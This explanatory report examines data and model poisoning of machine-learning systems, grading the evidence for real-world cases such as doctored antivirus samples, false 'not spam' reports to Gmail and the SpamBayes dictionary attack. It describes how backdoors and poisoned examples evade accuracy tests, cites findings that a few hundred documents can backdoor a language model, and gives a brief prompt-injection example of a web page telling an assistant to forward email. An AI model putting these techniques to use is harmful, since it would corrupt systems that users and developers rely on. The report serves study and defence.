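# Data and Model Poisoning Against Deployed Machine-Learning Systems: Evidence, Timing and Severity

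## What poisoning is, and what timing and severity mean

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that recognises junk email, engineers collect many messages, usually labelled as junk or not, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights, or parameters) until the model's answers match the labels. Poisoning means deliberately tampering with the examples, or with the model itself, so that the finished system behaves as the attacker wants.

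*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Generative models can also deteriorate without an attacker when they train on machine-made data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes this decline, called model collapse, from poisoning, partly because poisoning needs an adversary with a strategy.

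### Where an attacker can write to a model

A malware detector will serve as the running example. The security company that builds it first collects harmless and malicious files from customers, partners and public sharing services. Outsiders can influence the model without breaking into anything, because anyone can submit a file. Language models are exposed in the same way on a larger scale, because their developers collect text from web pages that other people own and edit. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, considers collection the stage most exposed to interference.

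A person or a program then labels each file. Malware companies often derive labels from existing antivirus signatures, so the person who uploads a file does not directly choose its label. In other fields, paid workers do the labelling, and a dishonest worker can enter wrong answers. Hershkovitz cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Much of that may be carelessness, but it would make deliberate mislabelling harder to detect. The company next cleans the data by removing duplicates and standardising its format, which may also remove the small irregularities that would have revealed tampered files.

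During training, mainly insiders and suppliers have the opportunity to poison a model. An employee with access to the training code can change it, and so can the maintainer of a software library that the code depends on or a cloud firm contracted to run the training. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that lowers accuracy on chosen categories by manipulating only the random numbers used in training. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a central server. Any participant can send a malicious change, and the server never sees the data behind it.

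After training, the company tests the model on examples it held back and then releases it. Many organisations start from a model that someone else has already trained, so the publisher had complete control over it before they received it. Some systems, security products in particular, keep retraining after release on the data they meet in use, which gives the outsider a second chance to poison them, now with a live system to observe. Vassilev and colleagues list three documented real-world cases: Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day; Google's Gmail spam filter; and the malware-sharing service VirusTotal. All three systems went on learning after release, and the attackers prepared their material with that in mind.

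Large language models go through this sequence more than once. Pretraining uses very large amounts of general text. Post-training, which turns the result into an assistant, uses much smaller sets of model answers and human ratings. A company may then fine-tune the assistant on its own records. Each round has its own data and suppliers. The later sets are small enough for a few bad examples to matter, and outside contractors often produce them. Researchers have studied how an attacker could infiltrate those contractors much less than they have studied tampering with the public web.

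### What the attacker changes, and what for

Data poisoning means adding, changing or relabelling training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves as the attacker wants. Model poisoning means changing the model directly, through its weights, its saved files, its training code or the updates sent to it. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers reserve "poisoning" for tampered data, while others also use it for handing the victim a finished, corrupted model. The distinction between data and model poisoning matters when judging how hard an attack is. An attacker who supplies a poisoned model can check that it works before passing it on, whereas one who poisons data has to rely on the victim's own training to produce the effect. Many published experiments make data poisoning easier by assuming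 that the attacker knows the training procedure.

Attackers also differ in their aims. In an availability attack, the attacker wants a general loss of accuracy. In the 2008 work on spam filters, for example, researchers made training "spam" out of long runs of words that appear in legitimate email, and the filter began to block genuine messages. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a wrong answer on one chosen input, such as a malicious program that the attacker wants the detector to pass as harmless, while the system handles everything else normally.

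A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a category of the researchers' choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that category. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a malware detector can reuse it on any number of programs, which makes it more valuable than a single wrong answer. It also requires more access, because the attacker must reach the training data and later put the trigger into the input. Vassilev and colleagues treat this double access as a defining requirement of backdoors. Fendley and colleagues allow for attacks whose trigger already occurs in ordinary use, such as a certain name in a question, so innocent users would set off the behaviour themselves.

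What an attacker can do depends largely on whether they control the labels. In label flipping, the attacker leaves an example unchanged but gives it the wrong label, such as marking a malicious file harmless. This is simple and needs little knowledge of the model, but lowering overall accuracy this way may take a large share of the data, and a person who looks at a flipped example can see that it is wrong. In a clean-label attack, the attacker does not control the labels, and every poisoned example is labelled correctly. For example, an attacker might submit many harmless programs that share an odd feature. The company correctly marks them harmless, and the detector may learn to treat the feature as a sign of safety. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that use false labels, but they are closer to what an outsider can do, since outsiders can usually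 submit material but not label it.

"More examples" can mean a larger number of poisoned examples or a higher poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that is poisoned. A rate of 0.1% amounts to 10 files in a collection of 10,000 but a million in a collection of a billion, so the rate alone is a poor measure of the work an attacker faces. Very large training sets are protected if an attack's success depends on the rate, because no attacker could plant enough files, but not if it depends on the absolute number. Laboratory experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) point to the absolute number, because 250 documents were enough whether they made up 0.0035% of the training text or 0.00016%.

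### Why an accuracy test can miss a backdoor

Counting right answers on held-back examples is a good check against a general loss of accuracy, since the damage shows up in the very figure the company is watching. Backdoors get past it because the test examples rarely contain the trigger. The arithmetic is short. Let *q* be the share of test inputs that carry the trigger, and let the attack success rate be the share of those inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. If the model errs whenever the attack works and answers correctly whenever it fails, then

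measured accuracy = (1 − *q*) × accuracy on clean inputs + *q* × (1 − attack success rate).

A backdoored detector might classify 98% of clean files correctly and misclassify 95% of files containing the trigger. Its measured accuracy would be 98% on a test set without the trigger, the same as for a sound model, and 97.99% if one of 10,000 test files contained it. To expose the backdoor, the tester would have to fill the test set with triggered files, which requires knowing the trigger the attacker chose. A targeted attack on one file is similarly hard to detect unless that file happens to be in the test set.

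Successful attackers preserve this normal appearance on purpose. Hershkovitz gives a rule of thumb that effective attacks keep accuracy on clean data within about 1% of the original. Searching the training data instead of testing the model helps only partly, because filters work better when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data than when the attack is small and careful. Vassilev and colleagues also report that, without some assumption about the attack, defenders cannot even in theory distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. Some defenses make such assumptions, for example that the trigger is a fixed patch in a fixed place, but they fail when the assumption is wrong.

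### Attacks that go by the same name

Evasion, prompt injection and corrupted retrieval documents all leave the model's weights unchanged. In evasion, the attacker disguises the input. For example, someone slightly alters a stop sign, and a vision system trained on clean data reads it as a speed limit sign. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads while working. A web page might contain an instruction to forward the user's email, which an AI assistant follows even though the user asked only for a summary. Corrupted retrieval documents affect systems that look up material before they answer. If someone puts a false refund policy into a company's internal wiki, the company's chatbot may repeat it to customers.

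Papers use the word "poisoning" for several kinds of attack, which can hide the differences between them. *RAGuard* (2026) presents a defence against "data poisoning", but the attacker it considers plants false passages in a document collection and has no access to the model's weights. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes "tool poisoning" as a form of prompt injection in which the instructions sit in the description of a tool that an AI system can use. Broader surveys may group attacks differently again. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts data poisoning in the same family as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a finished model to break its own safety rules.

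Reports count these attacks together partly because of loose wording, but also because the attacker's first move can be identical. One edited web page might enter a training set, be retrieved when a user asks a question, or carry an instruction to whatever system reads it. The symptoms overlap too. When malware gets past a detector, the customer cannot tell whether the file was well disguised or the detector was poisoned months earlier. Sometimes the categories also merge. Hershkovitz, who includes retrieval corruption under poisoning, points out that a company may later train its model on the same documents the model has been retrieving, which would put the false material into the weights.

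The distinction is still useful, mostly because it affects repair. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classes poisoning as persistent and prompt injection as transient. Retrieval corruption falls in between, since a false document can mislead many users but stops doing so once someone finds and deletes it. Deleting a poisoned training example does not repair a model that has already learned from it. A count of "poisoning incidents" that mixes all of these does not measure how often attackers corrupt training, though it may be a fair measure of trouble with AI systems.

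### Timing, severity and grades of evidence

Timing here means when attackers begin to use a method routinely, not when someone first shows it to be possible. The gap between the two can be long, and routine use may never begin if criminals have an easier method that works. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over part of the training process.

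Severity means how much harm an attack would do if it succeeded. It depends on how many systems the attack reaches, what those systems can do, and how long the harm lasts before repair. A poisoned spam filter misdirects mail, but a poisoned model that thousands of companies build on could do more harm, especially if some of them give it access to their accounts and code. Duration is harder to predict. According to Vassilev and colleagues, most backdoors planted through federated learning fade if the malicious participants stop taking part regularly, whereas researchers have shown that backdoors in pretrained models can survive a user's fine-tuning and even additional safety training. Because severity assumes that an attack succeeds, it doesn't predict whether or when one will. A person can consistently believe that poisoning is years from common use but would be very damaging, or that it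 already happens but does little harm.

Evidence about timing or severity comes in three grades. *Attempted in the field* means that someone tried to poison a system in real use, but the attempt had no effect or its effect is unknown. *Succeeded in the field* means that the model in use changed its behaviour and there is good reason to attribute the change to the attacker's material. *Succeeded in a laboratory* means that researchers poisoned a model under conditions they controlled and measured the result. An experiment on a commercial model still belongs in this grade if only the researchers used the poisoned version. Laboratory success can establish that a method works and what resources it requires under stated assumptions, but not that anyone has used it in the field. An attempt in the field shows that attackers are interested, but not whether they achieve their aims.

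Published lists of cases often mix different grades of evidence. The "real-world" case studies in Hershkovitz's memorandum include Tay, which is usually described as a successful attack in the field, and a 2018 research study of models that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin, which is laboratory work. The Russian-linked Pravda network falls between the two. It has placed manipulated content where developers may later collect it for training, which is an attempt at most, and only if its operators had AI models in mind. Hershkovitz writes in the memorandum's summary that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but later writes that attacks on the training of deployed language models "remain largely theoretical". Both statements can be true, but they concern different systems and rest on different grades of evidence.

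## Doctored samples sent to antivirus companies

Antivirus companies can't find every new malicious program on their own, so they rely on files sent in by customers, rivals and strangers. By 2012, someone had begun exploiting this to make antivirus products block harmless software. Microsoft and Kaspersky have both described how the attacks on them worked, which makes this one of the better-documented cases of outsiders corrupting a security product through its data. It is not known who carried out the attacks or whether any machine-learning model was trained on the files.

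### How one company's verdict becomes everyone's

Much of the sharing runs through VirusTotal, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a file. VirusTotal scans the file with the engines of more than 70 security companies, displays each engine's verdict and shares the file with those companies. A company whose engine missed the file therefore receives a copy and learns that its rivals consider it dangerous.

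Antivirus companies have reason to trust rivals' verdicts because they face far more new files than their analysts can study. Product tests gave them another reason. According to *On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, testers were scanning hundreds of thousands of samples and could check only some of them. For the rest, they relied on the source's reputation and other scanners' verdicts. A product that correctly ignored a harmless file could then lose marks for failing to detect it, so copying a rival's verdict could improve a product's score even when the rival was wrong.

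Panda Security's *Automated false positives* traces how one accidental error spread through the antivirus industry. In March 2010 Panda published a harmless program that let customers test their connection to its servers. Panda's own product flagged the file on purpose, and Symantec's marked it as uncommon. On 20 March Kaspersky's engine began to identify it as Bredolab, a real but unrelated family of malware. Six days later Fortinet's engine gave it the same name, including the variant letters, and by mid-May about twenty more engines were flagging it, many of them also as Bredolab. So many companies are unlikely to have chosen the same wrong name independently, though they may have independently distrusted such an unusual file.

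Zhu, Shi and colleagues studied the pattern on a larger scale in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*. They had 65 engines rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year, and found groups of engines whose verdicts were strongly correlated. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes their analysis of influence between engines as evidence that label copying is widespread. Correlation alone would not prove copying, because some companies license another company's engine or share an owner. *ClarAVy* (2025), which presents a tool for combining antivirus verdicts, treats part of the remaining correlation as poorly understood.

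Copying an error about an obscure test file does little damage, but an attacker can do more by taking a copy of a widely used program and adding material that antivirus systems associate with malware. When an antivirus company receives the altered copy, its software flags it and writes a signature, a rule for recognising the file in future. Most of the altered copy is identical to the genuine program, so a signature based on the shared part matches both. The antivirus product then quarantines the genuine program on customers' computers. The attacker doesn't need to alter the genuine file or break into any system, and any company that copies the verdict or the signature may repeat the mistake.

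### Experiments by Kaspersky and Dr.Web

In early 2010 Kaspersky, the Moscow antivirus company, ran a test to show journalists how detections spread from one antivirus company to others. It was repeating a German computer magazine's test. The magazine had made a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal, and some months later more than 20 scanners flagged the file. According to Securelist, Kaspersky made 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 repeatedly over the following days. After ten days other companies were flagging all ten of the falsely marked files, with up to 14 companies flagging a single file.

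The ten unmarked files could have served as a control by showing how many products flag such files without a Kaspersky detection to copy, but Kaspersky's post gives no result for them. The omission matters because Kaspersky conceded that aggressive heuristics (rules of thumb that flag files for looking unusual) probably caused some of the detections. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), from the rival company ESET, accepted that a false positive could spread through the industry very quickly, but argued that blind faith in Kaspersky was not the only cause. The two companies soon settled most of their disagreement, and in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Magnus Kalkuhl of Kaspersky and David Harley of ESET agreed that the problem was real and biased comparative tests.

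The experiment was more realistic than a laboratory test because customers were using the products, and it was harmless because nobody needed the files. Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, reported a similar experiment from 2012 or earlier. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, that Dr.Web had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of the products did a week later. Dr.Web never marked the files as malicious itself. If Sharov's account is right, a false verdict can start spreading without any company planting it, because small changes to a clean file may cause a few engines to flag it, and others then follow.

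### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

In November 2012 Kaspersky's products began to block three popular programs: the client for the games platform Steam, the games centre of the Russian company Mail.ru, and the Chinese messaging program QQ. Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, explained in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015) that its laboratory had for several months been receiving altered copies of these programs, several dozen in all, through VirusTotal and similar channels. Someone had inserted malicious code exactly where automated systems would look for it, which suggested to the company that the sender might know how different firms' detection algorithms worked. Kaspersky's systems stored the copies as malware. Its products began blocking the real programs only when their owners released updates, because the new versions closely resembled the stored copies.

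Microsoft's account is the fullest. Jia and Batchelder (2013) gave it in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, an abstract for that year's Virus Bulletin conference, an annual meeting of the antivirus industry. They wrote that on 7 March 2013 Microsoft's product wrongly identified three programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a file utility. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Its staff found that somebody had fed the company's automated systems hundreds of doctored clean files the day before.

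The slides for the talk *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) report a first wave of about 300 files between 6 March and 12 April. The sender uploaded them to VirusTotal through Tor, which hides where traffic comes from. To make each file, the sender pasted fragments of antivirus companies' own signatures into a clean file, so that engines would recognise the fragments as signs of malware. Microsoft's system classified the files as disguised malware and wrote a "proactive" signature, a rule broad enough to catch relatives of a known file. It based the rule on the clean part of the file, so the rule matched genuine software. Many other companies also wrote signatures for the doctored files and shared the files further, and the slides mention a partner's false positive on a copied signature.

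From 29 April about 2,000 more files arrived, this time junk that no user would ever run. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the sender was looking for a weakness in Microsoft's narrower signatures, which recognised a file by its checksum, a short number computed from the contents. Two different files can share a checksum, so an attacker could engineer a malicious file to match a harmless one of their choice, and blocking the first would also block the second. The junk files came close to causing a false positive in this way. Microsoft searched the preceding three months for an actual targeted attack and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. The slides open with a warning that "a new bad guy" was turning antivirus products into weapons, which is a stronger claim than this search supports. The evidence fits somebody probing the system and doing damage in the process, whether or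 not the damage was the purpose.

Some of the files ended up in the tests that had encouraged copying. Two of them appeared in the August test set of AV-Test, a testing company, because antivirus firms had passed them to services that pool samples, which passed them to testers. The testers screened their samples but ultimately trusted files that came from antivirus companies. A product could have lost marks for correctly not flagging those two files.

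Other firms also received doctored files. Menn (2015) collected their recollections in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, a Reuters report. Avast staff had found a wide range of altered network drivers, with duplicates for different language versions. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, AVG's former chief technology officer, recalled waves of bad samples about four times a year for around four years, the last in early 2013. He said they stopped after AVG set up special filters and improved its engine.

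The evidence is stronger for some of these cases than for others. Microsoft's was a successful attack on a deployed product. The company identified the files, explained the fault they exploited and described it to its competitors. The attack on Kaspersky probably succeeded too, though the evidence is the company's own account. Executives at Avast and AVG described attempts but didn't say how many genuine files their products had blocked as a result. The total damage is also unknown. Security executives told Reuters that false positives have many causes and that companies often catch them after only a few customers have been affected.

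The companies could also fix the weakness. Microsoft began to detect doctored clean files automatically and to use only narrow signatures on them. It required those signatures to match a longer, more reliable fingerprint of the file. It also proposed that companies vouch for the origin of the samples they shared. By 2015 security executives considered false positives much less of a problem, partly because companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it.

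### The accusation against Kaspersky

Menn's report of 14 August 2015 was mainly about who was responsible. Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees said the company had secretly tricked rivals into flagging clean files for more than ten years, most intensively between 2009 and 2013. In their account, company researchers spent weeks or months at a time working out how competitors' products detected malware, then doctored common files and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. They said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish smaller companies he thought were copying his software, and that the company also wanted market share.

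Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said that the 2010 test was a single experiment with 20 harmless files, that it had made the experiment public afterwards, and that it had been a victim itself. When Reuters followed up later that month with emails from anonymous sources, Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails might not be genuine.

There are some reasons to take the accusation seriously. Both sources claimed to belong to a small group that knew about the operation, and Kaspersky had a motive, since it had complained publicly about copycats in 2010. The method the sources described also matches what Microsoft saw, but Microsoft had presented that method at a conference two years earlier, so an accurate description in 2015 does not show inside knowledge. The sources declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence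 linking Kaspersky to the attack involving printer software. The 2010 experiment shows that Kaspersky understood the weakness, but everyone who had read about the experiment understood it too, so it is weak evidence either way.

Others in the industry had different suspects. Ondrej Vlcek, Avast's chief operating officer, suspected well-equipped malware writers who "wanted to have some fun" at the industry's expense. Antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks. According to Eugene Kaspersky, the participants considered whether the culprit was another antivirus company or a powerful attacker who was adjusting malware to avoid detection. His company nevertheless told Reuters that it did not believe any antivirus company was responsible. Sharov, who had no obvious reason to protect a competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity that he was not sure Kaspersky would have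 attacked other firms deliberately.

Nobody has publicly established who sent the files. An investigation might have narrowed down the possibilities, but Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit because he cared more about fixing the industry's reliance on trust. The use of Tor would have made the search hard anyway. Whoever sent them, the files existed and made at least Microsoft's product block genuine software.

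### The ransomware variants of 2020

Lists of attacks on machine learning include a later episode on VirusTotal, for which there is much less evidence. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. According to the entry in *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, many samples had reached a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, code that was between 74% and 98% similar, and the same compile time, which is the recorded time at which a program was built. The researchers concluded that someone had created many mutants from one original using metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code into different-looking versions. Some of the mutants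 would not run, but antivirus engines still assigned them to the same family.

The step from there to poisoning is an assertion. Christiaan Beek of McAfee reported the case, and two early versions of MITRE's text survive in copies of its public code repository. MITRE's *added VirusTotal case-study* ends with the claim that the samples poisoned the models used to identify the ransomware. In the other version, which the GitHub user keithmanville (2020) saved on 3 December in *added VirusTotal case-study*, the claim is that the samples poisoned the dataset the models use. These claims differ because a dataset can contain bad samples without any model becoming worse. The first version gives "None" as its source, and the list of references in the current catalogue is still empty.

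MITRE's entry omits the details needed to judge the case: the ransomware family, the number of samples, which companies trained on them, and how well their detectors worked before and after. It lists the actor as unknown. It is also unclear what harm the samples would do. The mutants contained ransomware code, so calling them ransomware was not a gross error. A detector trained on them might learn to treat traces of the rewriting tool as signs of ransomware, and then flag harmless programs that carry the same traces. Or companies might waste effort on files that could not hurt anyone, which Batchelder and Jia had already listed as a cost of fake samples.

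Intent is just as uncertain, because people upload machine-altered malware for other reasons. In June 2019 Zhu and colleagues made 120 disguised variants of four ransomware programs and submitted them to VirusTotal, because they needed malware that no engine had seen before. They used different tools and checked that every variant still worked, so these were probably not the files McAfee found, but they would have looked rather similar to an outside observer. A criminal might also upload variants to see which ones escape detection.

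On this evidence, the case is at most an attempted poisoning in the field, and only if whoever made the variants meant to mislead a detector. Vassilev and colleagues count VirusTotal among their three documented real-world cases of poisoning. If they were relying on this episode, that description overstates the evidence.

### Whether this counts as poisoning machine learning

Strictly defined, the attacks of 2012 and 2013 do not count as poisoning of a machine-learning system, because a program can write signatures without a trained model. Batchelder and Jia describe a system that classified each file using an analysis of the file, its reputation and other companies' verdicts, then generated a signature, but they do not mention Microsoft retraining a model on the doctored files. The repair was also much easier than fixing a poisoned model would be, since Microsoft only had to correct three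 faulty detections.

There is also a good case for the broader reading. An outsider supplied examples, an automated system drew a general rule from them, and the rule then misclassified files the outsider had never sent. Poisoning works this way whether the rule is a signature or a model's weights, and Jia and Batchelder themselves used the word "poisoned". Outsiders usually can't control how their samples are labelled, but the attackers got around this by designing clean files that the antivirus company would mislabel.

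False verdicts can also become training data. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal and found 50 that counted a file as malicious if a single engine flagged it. Under that rule, one induced false positive is enough to put a harmless program into a training set as malware. In laboratory research, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) used this route to attack malware classifiers. Requiring several engines to agree helps, but less than the number of engines suggests, because some follow the verdicts of others. *ClarAVy* counts engines with known ties as one vote when they agree, but it can't correct for ties that nobody has discovered.

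The strict reading is safer for estimating how often attackers poison machine learning, because Microsoft's and Kaspersky's accounts end with the faulty detections and don't show that any false verdict was used to train a model. The distinction hardly matters for judging whether attackers will try to corrupt a security company's data, since someone did so repeatedly and needed only an anonymous connection, a public upload page and some knowledge of how the products worked.

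## False reports sent to Gmail's spam filter

Email users can mark messages as "spam" or "not spam", and the provider's filter learns from both. A spammer who controls enough accounts can therefore supply the labels as well as the messages, whereas whoever sent doctored files to the antivirus companies could choose only the files. Google has reported at least four large attempts to do this to Gmail in the winter of 2017–18, but has not reported whether any of them worked.

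### How a click becomes a training label

*The War Against Spam*, a 2007 paper by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail used users' reports of "spam" and "not spam". Gmail kept a reputation for each source of mail, such as an internet address or a domain, by counting the spam and legitimate messages that came from it. The counts came partly from automatic classification and partly from users' reports, and Gmail immediately treated mail from sources with very low reputations as spam. It also used the reports to train a program that produced new filtering rules. A false "not spam" report could therefore help a spammer both by improving the sender's reputation and by training the program to treat the message's contents as harmless.

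Gmail relied heavily on users' reports but had trouble getting enough of them. People report only the filter's mistakes, and many hardly ever open their spam folder, so honest "not spam" reports are especially rare. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a sample of reports from a large email provider that contained about 1.5 million "spam" reports a day and only 30,000 "not spam" reports. An attacker who sent 10,000 false reports a day would have increased the number of "spam" reports by less than 1%, or the number of "not spam" reports by a third.

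Accounts are not hard to get. Taylor and his co-authors wrote that spammers were using programs to create thousands of them and passing the CAPTCHAs to people, some of whom solved them unwittingly. The spammers wanted the accounts for sending mail, but they could also have used them to file false reports.

False reports can also hurt legitimate senders. Fastmail's *What if “This is spam” really isn't?* explains that content filters extract the web and email addresses in a reported message, so a competitor who reports a company's newsletter might get the company's address treated as a sign of spam. Zheleva and her co-authors thought personal mail was fairly safe from this, because the attacker would have to report a nearly identical message. They considered newsletters more exposed, since some recipients do regard them as spam and a false report looks like an honest one.

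### What Google disclosed

Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw Gmail's filter off by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In the terms used earlier, this is label flipping. Bursztein calls it "model skewing" because the spammers aim to move the boundary between good and bad mail in their favour.

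He does not say how many reports or accounts the spammers used, who they were, or how Google noticed them. Nor does he say whether more spam reached users' inboxes as a result, so the post does not establish that the spammers succeeded. He wrote it as an overview for people building their own defences and deliberately left out technical detail, so the omission isn't evidence either way. The attempts are credible, because Google could see the reports and had no obvious reason to invent them, but nobody outside the company has been able to check.

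The effect may have been small. Gmail's verdict combined a sender reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and other techniques that Bursztein kept secret, so skewing one part would not necessarily have changed the result. But he says the spammers kept trying, perhaps because it worked, or perhaps only because it took little effort.

Google has said that its models, together with its other protections, help to block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. This overall figure does not settle the matter, because a spammer cares about one campaign. A campaign that made up one in every 2,000 spam messages could get through completely without pulling the figure below 99.9%, provided the filter stopped nearly everything else.

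Google does not appear to have published a fuller account of manipulated reports since 2018. Gmail still used reports from users in 2024, when Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* announced a language model that "reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam daily". Google presented the figure as an improvement in catching spam, though a model that reads the reported messages might also catch false reports.

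An earlier case offers better evidence of scale. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) analysed four months of users' votes at a large web mail provider. They found that spammers had taken over other people's accounts and were using bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Their detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a reported false positive rate of 0.17%. They explain that the votes caused spam to be labelled as legitimate, which let the spammers' internet addresses keep sending for longer. This is closer to evidence of a successful attack on a deployed filter than anything Google has disclosed, although a count of suspicious accounts does not measure how much extra spam got through. Spammers were therefore using the method at least six years before the attempts Bursztein described.

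Lists of real-world poisoning often include both Gmail and Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot. *Building Trustworthy AI* (Nisos, 2024), a security company's overview, cites both as demonstrations of the practical risks. The evidence for Gmail is harder to check, because only Google could see what happened inside its filter, whereas anyone on Twitter could read Tay's offensive posts. Even those posts are not conclusive evidence of poisoning, since a chatbot can repeat a user's words without having learned from them.

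### How false reports shift a spam score

A simpler filter than Gmail's makes the mechanism easier to follow. SpamBayes is a free program that learns how strongly each word suggests spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), give the formula it starts from, which can be written as

spam score of a word = *s* / (*s* + *h*),

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A score near 1 suggests spam, a score near 0 suggests legitimate mail, and 0.5 suggests neither.

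Suppose the training set has 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and a word occurs in 400 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.01), or about 0.98. An attacker then gets 200 of those 400 spam messages relabelled as legitimate. The word now occurs in 200 of the remaining 800 spam messages (25%) and in 210 of the 1,200 messages now labelled legitimate (17.5%). Its score falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.175), or about 0.59.

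SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6 when it classifies a message, so the word has gone from strong evidence of spam to no evidence. (SpamBayes also pulls each score towards a default value, but the adjustment is tiny for a word it has seen 410 times.) One word rarely decides the classification, because SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 words. But the relabelled messages would presumably share many words, and the scores of all those words would fall.

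A provider can limit the shift by giving less weight to reports from accounts it has little reason to trust. If each report has a weight of 0.1, the filter counts the reported message as one-tenth legitimate and nine-tenths spam, so the 200 false reports have the effect of 20.

| Weight of each false report | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Spam score |
|---|---|---|---|
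| 0 (ignored) | 40.0% | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 38.8% | 2.9% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 10.0% | 0.77 |
| 1 (fully trusted) | 25.0% | 17.5% | 0.59 |

Bursztein similarly recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving a user's reports less weight as their number grows. If ten accounts had sent the 200 false reports and the provider counted only two from each, the score would again be 0.93. A cap is less useful against an attacker with 200 accounts, and much less useful against one with a million.

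The provider also has to decide which accounts to trust. Cloudmark, which says it filters mail for some 180 million people, rates reporters by how often other recipients have agreed with them. Zheleva and her co-authors published the full details of a similar scheme. Each account has a trust score between 0 and 1. The score rises by α × (1 − trust) on each day that the account is among the first to report a message the system then recognises as spam. It falls by β × trust each time the account reports recognised spam as "not spam". If α is 0.1, a new account needs at least 22 such days of early reports to reach a trust of 0.9. If β is 0.9, a single false report then cuts that to 0.09.

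In a simulation of the scheme, 15% of users were malicious. They sent half of each day's reports and reported truthfully 30% of the time. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, practically none of them remained in the trusted group, but this strict setting admitted only 78% of the honest users. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, all the honest users were admitted, and malicious users made up 14% of the group. Malicious users who reported truthfully most of the time could get in even under the strict setting, but they stayed below 20% of the trusted group as long as they held a small share of all accounts.

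These results are encouraging, but the attempts on Gmail would have been a harder test. Zheleva and her co-authors designed their scheme for "spam" reports, and they expected a version for "not spam" reports to be harder to build because ordinary users make so few of them. Their scheme also penalises a false "not spam" report only after the system has recognised the message as spam, which may be too late for a new campaign. Accounts stolen from real people, like those Ramachandran and colleagues found, may already have a good record from their owners' use.

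### The SpamBayes experiment

Nelson and colleagues measured how much damage an outsider could do to SpamBayes without controlling any labels. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains its filter on the mail it receives and correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam. Unlike the Gmail spammers, the attacker wanted the filter to block legitimate mail, and used the availability attack described earlier, sending spam full of ordinary words. Users might then switch the filter off, which would also let the spam in.

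For the main test, the researchers trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the email of Enron, the collapsed US energy company. They then added attack messages to the training data and tested the filter on messages they had held back. One version of the attack message contained all 98,568 words of an English dictionary. Another contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, and worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. With only 101 attack messages, 1% of the training data, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

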